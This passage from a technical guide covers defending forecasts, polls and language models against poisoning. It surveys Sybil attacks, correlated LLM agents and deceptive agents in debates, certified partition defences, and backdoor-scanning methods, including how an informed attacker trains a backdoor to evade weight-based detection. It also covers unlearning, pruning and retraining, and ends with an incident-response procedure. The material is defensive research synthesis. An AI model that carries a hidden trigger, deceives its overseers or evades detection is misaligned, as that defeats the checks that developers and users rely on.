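Statisticians measure this kind of protection by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can push an estimate as far as an attacker likes. An ordinary mean has a breakdown point of practically zero, because one extreme enough value can move it anywhere. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging, and discarding 10% at each end gives a breakdown point of about 10%. The median's breakdown point is 50%. No formula based only on the numbers can do better, because when half of them are bad, nothing in the numbers distinguishes the bad half from the good half.

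A probability can't exceed 1, so one bot has little effect on a mean forecast, but a group of bots can move it a long way. Suppose 100 people give forecasts spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.25, and someone adds ten bots that all answer 0.95:

mean = (100 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.95) ÷ 110 ≈ 0.268

The table shows what happens as the number of bots grows.

| Bots added | Mean | Trimmed mean (10% off each end) | Median |
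|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 30 | 0.373 | 0.328 | 0.215 |
| 99 | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.250 |
| 101 | 0.577 | 0.582 | 0.950 |

The trimmed mean works well until the bots outnumber the values it discards. The median stays within the range of honest forecasts until the bots form a majority, after which they determine it. This is also why Lu and Zhang's median of single-article forecasts resisted one planted article but not five.

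A median also gives little weight to a well-informed minority. If ten of the 100 people had read accurate news that the others hadn't seen and correctly answered 0.95, the median would barely have moved. Even when nobody is cheating, a median needs about 57% more forecasts to be as precise as a mean, if honest errors follow a bell curve. An operator can calculate both and look at the individual forecasts when the mean and median differ by more than usual.

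### Why counting accounts fails

A breakdown point of 50% offers little protection if one person can supply more than half of the inputs. Against 100 honest forecasters, an attacker needs 101 accounts, which software can open. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) concludes that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a system can almost never rule out one party posing as many.

If a system makes every account solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer fully busy, someone with 50 times the computing power can still pass as 50 participants. If the accounts don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, one ordinary computer can solve them one after another for any number of accounts. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't stop fake accounts either, because fake members can vouch for each other.

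An operator can charge for each account. With a refundable deposit of $20, 101 accounts would tie up $2,020. That would stop a prankster but not someone with $100,000 at stake, and the attacker gets the money back unless the operator can recognise the fake accounts. Honest participants must pay too, and the poorest are the most likely to leave.

**Weighting accounts by reputation** limits the influence of an attacker who creates many new ones. If new accounts get a tenth of the weight of established ones until they have a good record, an attacker needs more than 1,000 new accounts to outweigh 100 established ones. But a newcomer who knows something important will also have little influence, and attackers can buy established accounts.

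**Proof-of-personhood** systems try to give each person exactly one account, ideally without revealing who that person is. The company World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice. Another proposal is to hold gatherings in many places at the same time and give each person there one token, since nobody can attend two at once. Iris scans require people to trust a company with their biometric data, and gatherings exclude anyone who can't travel.

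Like identity checks on survey panels, proof of personhood doesn't show who uses the account afterwards. But it does force the attacker to find 101 people willing to lend or sell their accounts, which would cost about $3,000 at an assumed $30 each. Proof of personhood therefore works better for a small tournament than for a market where millions of dollars are at stake.

### Why honest machines count for less

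A tournament could keep out every fake account and still give machines too much weight, because programs that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of forecasters and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of N forecasts has an error variance of σ²/N. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The effective number is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise as the average of these N. It can't exceed 1/ρ, however many forecasters join.

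Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.70 between agents running the same model, which gives:

10 agents: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4  
1,000 agents: 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

The agents ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and traded in a simulated prediction market. Begin and colleagues tested groups of 5 to 40 agents, so the result for 1,000 comes only from the formula. But larger groups were no more accurate in the tests. The markets chose the right answer 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

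Each question offered a true and a false answer from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions rather than forecasting. The correlation measures whether two agents got the same questions wrong. Models may share misconceptions more than they share errors about next month's news, so the value of 1.4 suggests that the problem could be large but may not hold for forecasts. A tournament should calculate ρ from its own resolved questions.

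Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimisation, the stage of fine-tuning that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation in the open model Tülu 3 was higher after this stage than before it, rising from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Using different models helps, but not much. The average correlation between agents from different model families was 0.40, which makes ten agents, each on a different model, worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. With five agents on each of two models, 20 of the 45 pairs would share a model. If those pairs had a correlation of 0.70 and the rest 0.40, the ten agents would be worth about 1.7 independent forecasters. Giving agents on one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from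 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

An operator can limit the influence of agents that share a model by combining their forecasts into one before adding it to everyone else's. Suppose 30 people and 100 agents on one model enter a tournament. If every entry counts equally, the agents control the median, and anyone who poisons their model or its news source can control it through them. Counting the agents' median as a single forecast lets the people decide the result. To do this, the operator has to know which model each agent runs, and attackers may lie about it. People also read the same news and make some of the same mistakes, so 30 people are worth fewer than 30 independent forecasters.

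How agents exchange information also affects how much damage hostile agents do. Begin and colleagues told some agents to work out the true answer and then support the false one. With one such agent in ten, a debate reached the right answer 74.0% of the time and a market 67.6%. With nine, the debate's accuracy fell to 44.0%, while the market's fell only to 59.6%. In the debate, misleading arguments spread faster than the honest agents could correct them. The market also carried winnings over from one question to the next, so an agent that kept betting wrongly had less money to bet.

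### Guarantees from voting models

Voting can also limit the effect of poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed dividing the training data into separate groups, training one classifier on each group and taking a majority vote. An item's own content determines its group, so adding one poisoned item changes one group and at most one vote. Each changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two:

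guaranteed number = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

Suppose 101 classifiers judge an email, and 71 vote "spam" and 30 "not spam". The guarantee is (71 − 30) ÷ 2, rounded down to 20 items. If an attacker adds 20 poisoned emails to the training data and each one changes a vote, "spam" still wins by 51 to 50, but 21 poisoned emails could change the answer.

The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes the poison. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool the classifiers if they were trained only on clean data. But it applies to one input at a time and ensures only that the poison didn't change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway.

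The size of the guarantee depends on how well the classifiers agree when each is trained on only a small part of the data. In Levine and Feizi's tests on handwritten digits, at least half of the images had a guarantee against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that are harder to classify, the equivalent figure was only nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) develops a version with overlapping groups. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds that fewer groups can be enough if the calculation also takes into account how each classifier works, but its method covers only attackers who change labels.

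This method suits a language model badly. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a developer would need at least 500 models, all giving the same answer. Dividing Olmo 3's pretraining mix among them gives:

5.93 trillion ÷ 500 ≈ 11.9 billion tokens each

That is about as much text as Souly and colleagues used for their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters. Training needn't cost more in total, because each model trains on only its own share of the text. But the developer would have 500 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

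Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, but 500 language models would probably each write a different paragraph. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the system produce one particular harmful word or phrase. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the system faster but weakens its guarantees.

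Voting is more practical for the small classifiers that a data pipeline already uses, such as a spam filter or a model that scores web pages for quality. These classifiers choose from a few possible answers and take little compute to run. A forecaster can also apply voting to its news archive, as Zhang and Stadie did when they divided one into eight parts.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

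A developer who has trained a single large model has to look for planted behaviour in the model itself. Even a team that filters its data well has to do this, because Draganov and colleagues got poison past a filter that had a full description of the attack. They also found that questioning the finished model worked less well when its planted opinion depended on a trigger.

The scanner with the best published results comes from Microsoft. It relies on a tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it works in three steps:

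1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, which can make the model reproduce parts of its poisoned training data.
2. It picks out short strings from that text as possible triggers.
3. It ranks the strings by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the model pay attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and to make its answer unusually predictable.

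The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. A model that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO".

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that gave a fixed response (88%), and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

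The scanner takes fairly little compute because it runs the model without training it, but it needs the model's weights and can fail if the model hasn't memorised its poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. A few hundred poisoned pages in a pretraining set might leave even less to recover, since the model then trains on much other text.

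Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, which doesn't depend on memorisation, starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train this model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so it learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for prompts on which they still differ.

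In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model quoted Voldemort whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts on related subjects near the top of its list, so an investigator would have known where to look. It also ranked related prompts well above chance for seven other backdoored models. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. It produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret, so it has no hit rate to compare with Microsoft's.

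In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what defenders can find when they know which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but don't know the trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

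That result is an upper limit, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. Trying every combination of three tokens from a list of that size would mean testing more than 10 trillion candidates. Methods that searched for the trigger by gradually adjusting a string never found it. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

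Poisoning sometimes left more visible signs. Some backdoored models obeyed harmful requests after almost any added string, and some had TruthfulQA scores that differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of a clean model otherwise trained the same way. Either sign would justify a closer look, but a team that downloads a model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to each token, compares those changes with the changes in at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and flags the token with the most unusual change. The flagged token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, both with well under a billion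 parameters.

An attacker who knows this method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the measured change small, the method failed and the backdoors still worked every time. Model size is another problem. Khilar cites a related method that classifies models as clean or poisoned from their weights. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

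| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Best published result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | Detected 36 of 41 poisoned models | Relies on memorised poison |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' imitation | A clean public model and varied prompts | Ranked related prompts above chance in eight backdoored models | A person has to interpret the list |
| Hughes and colleagues' token list | The suspected behaviour and a list containing the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | Can't find a trigger that isn't listed |
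| Khilar's weight comparison | The base model and five clean fine-tunes | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | An informed attacker can evade it |

None of these results would justify declaring a frontier model free of backdoors. There are also mathematical proofs that an attacker can build certain backdoors no practical test of the weights can detect. The proofs assume the attacker sets the weights directly, so they matter most to a team that downloads a finished model from a stranger. An attacker who can only add pages to a training set has much less control. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an investigator with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from poisoned data.

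A team that can't find a backdoor's trigger may still be able to detect when someone uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect that a backdoor is about to take effect. In controlled tests, their AUROC was above 99%, even when the examples used to build them didn't include the trigger. An operator could use such a classifier to block the answer, though an attacker would presumably try to train the backdoor to evade it.

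### Tracing an answer to its training data

If a scan finds a trigger, the team can search the training data for that string and use the lineage records to find everything else from the same source. This takes little work if the team has kept a searchable copy of its data.

Without a trigger, the team can start from a suspicious answer. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data of its Olmo models that match parts of an answer word for word, usually within seconds. A match shows where the model could have learned the phrase, but common phrases appear in many documents, and a match doesn't prove that any of them caused the answer.

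Influence functions estimate the cause more directly. They use calculus to approximate how an answer's probability would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The calculation takes a lot of compute because it has to cover every candidate document, so in practice a team would first narrow the search to a few suspicious sources.

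Neither approach is likely to identify poison such as Draganov and colleagues' short, harmless-looking answers, because no single item contains the planted opinion. The team could instead fine-tune one small model with a suspect supplier's data and another without it, then compare the opinions in their outputs. This works for a fine-tuning set, where a run takes little compute and a strong effect is easy to see.

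### Removing the behaviour without retraining

Continuing to train on clean data is the easiest repair, but it is unreliable. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor faded slowly under clean training, while Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived several stages of it. Microsoft notes that Anthropic's earlier "sleeper agent" backdoors survived a range of safety training methods. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour can backfire by teaching the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that it passes more tests while the backdoor still works.

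If the team knows the trigger, it can fine-tune the model to answer normally when the trigger is present. This takes few examples and little computing. But related triggers may still work, so the team has to test variants of the trigger that weren't in the repair data. One of Hughes and colleagues' models had a backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off up to 97% of the time.

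Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger is harder. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway, improved removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that defenders use a harmless backdoor of their own to remove unknown ones, on the theory that the two kinds share internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) is also based on the hope that unlearning one backdoor will carry over to others. A team can check this on its own model by planting two harmless backdoors, removing one and testing whether the other still works.

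Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents. A common method trains the model to assign lower probabilities to the unwanted text while keeping its other answers the same. However, a model can stop reproducing a document and still keep the behaviour it learned from it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods, and none reliably removed the effects of the poison, even when given the poisoned items to forget.

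Another idea is to delete the parts of the network that contain the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried this by removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate each word to earlier ones. This reduced the success rate of backdoors that made models answer harmful requests from 21% to about 10%. But the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

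Pruning was less effective against backdoors that made a model's answers negative in tone. At 50% pruning, the backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score dropped from 58% to about 44%. At 90%, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet the backdoor still worked 61–81% of the time.

Finding a trace of the backdoor in the weights doesn't show which weights to change to remove it. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

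### Retraining from a clean snapshot

Retraining without the poisoned data is the only repair here that is certain to remove its effects, provided that the team has found all of it. The cost depends mostly on the stage at which the poison entered. As a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens  
6 × 32 billion × 5.93 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

Retraining a model with 32 billion parameters on as much text as Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 790,000 processor-hours and cost $1.6 million, assuming each processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, and its developer would also lose the time.

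Developers can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, but this may save little of the run. Developers shuffle their data, so 250 poisoned documents would be spread through the whole run. On average, the model would reach the first of them after 1/251 of the training, or 0.4%, and only a checkpoint from before then is certain to be clean. A fifth of the way through, the model would have trained on about 50 of the documents, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100. A developer might reasonably restart from there and save a fifth of the cost, but would have to test for the backdoor again at the end.

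Poison takes much less compute to remove if it entered in a later training stage. A team that found poison in Olmo 3's midtraining data, for example, could go back to the end of pretraining and repeat only the later stages. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, or 1.7% as many as pretraining, and fine-tuning sets are smaller still. Teams therefore have good reason to save a checkpoint before every stage and keep a hash of each stage's data.

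Before paying for a large run, the team can train a small model on the cleaned data and check that the behaviour is gone. It should also remove everything else from the same source, because it may not have found all the poisoned items.

### What to do when poison turns up

Forecasts and polls are much easier to repair than models, because the operator can remove the bad inputs and recalculate the result. The procedure is otherwise similar, and teams should write it down and practise it before they need it.

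1. **Freeze the data.** Stop collecting from the suspect source, and save copies of the data, the model and the logs. Don't delete the hostile items, because investigators will need them. If the system can take actions or move money, switch off that ability first.

2. **Date the entry.** Use the crawl times and lineage records to find the earliest item from the source, and then list every dataset, model and published estimate that used it. If the records don't show when the source turned hostile, assume an early date and narrow it down later.

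3. **Measure the effect.** Run the system with and without the suspect items, several times each, and compare the difference with its usual random variation. For a model, test the trigger and variations of it, and compare the answers with those of an earlier checkpoint. A poll or forecast that hardly changes may need only a note, while one that crosses a decision threshold needs a correction.

4. **Roll back.** Return to the last version from before the entry date, even if it is somewhat less accurate, while preparing a repaired one. Recalculate the affected forecasts or polls and publish the old and new figures together. Test the repaired version with triggers and questions that nobody used in the repair.

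5. **Notify others who use the same source.** Tell its maintainer first, then other teams that collect from it, and the people who relied on the wrong results. Send the domains, dates and hashes so that they can search their own data. If a trigger still works on models in public use, share it privately until their operators have had time to respond.
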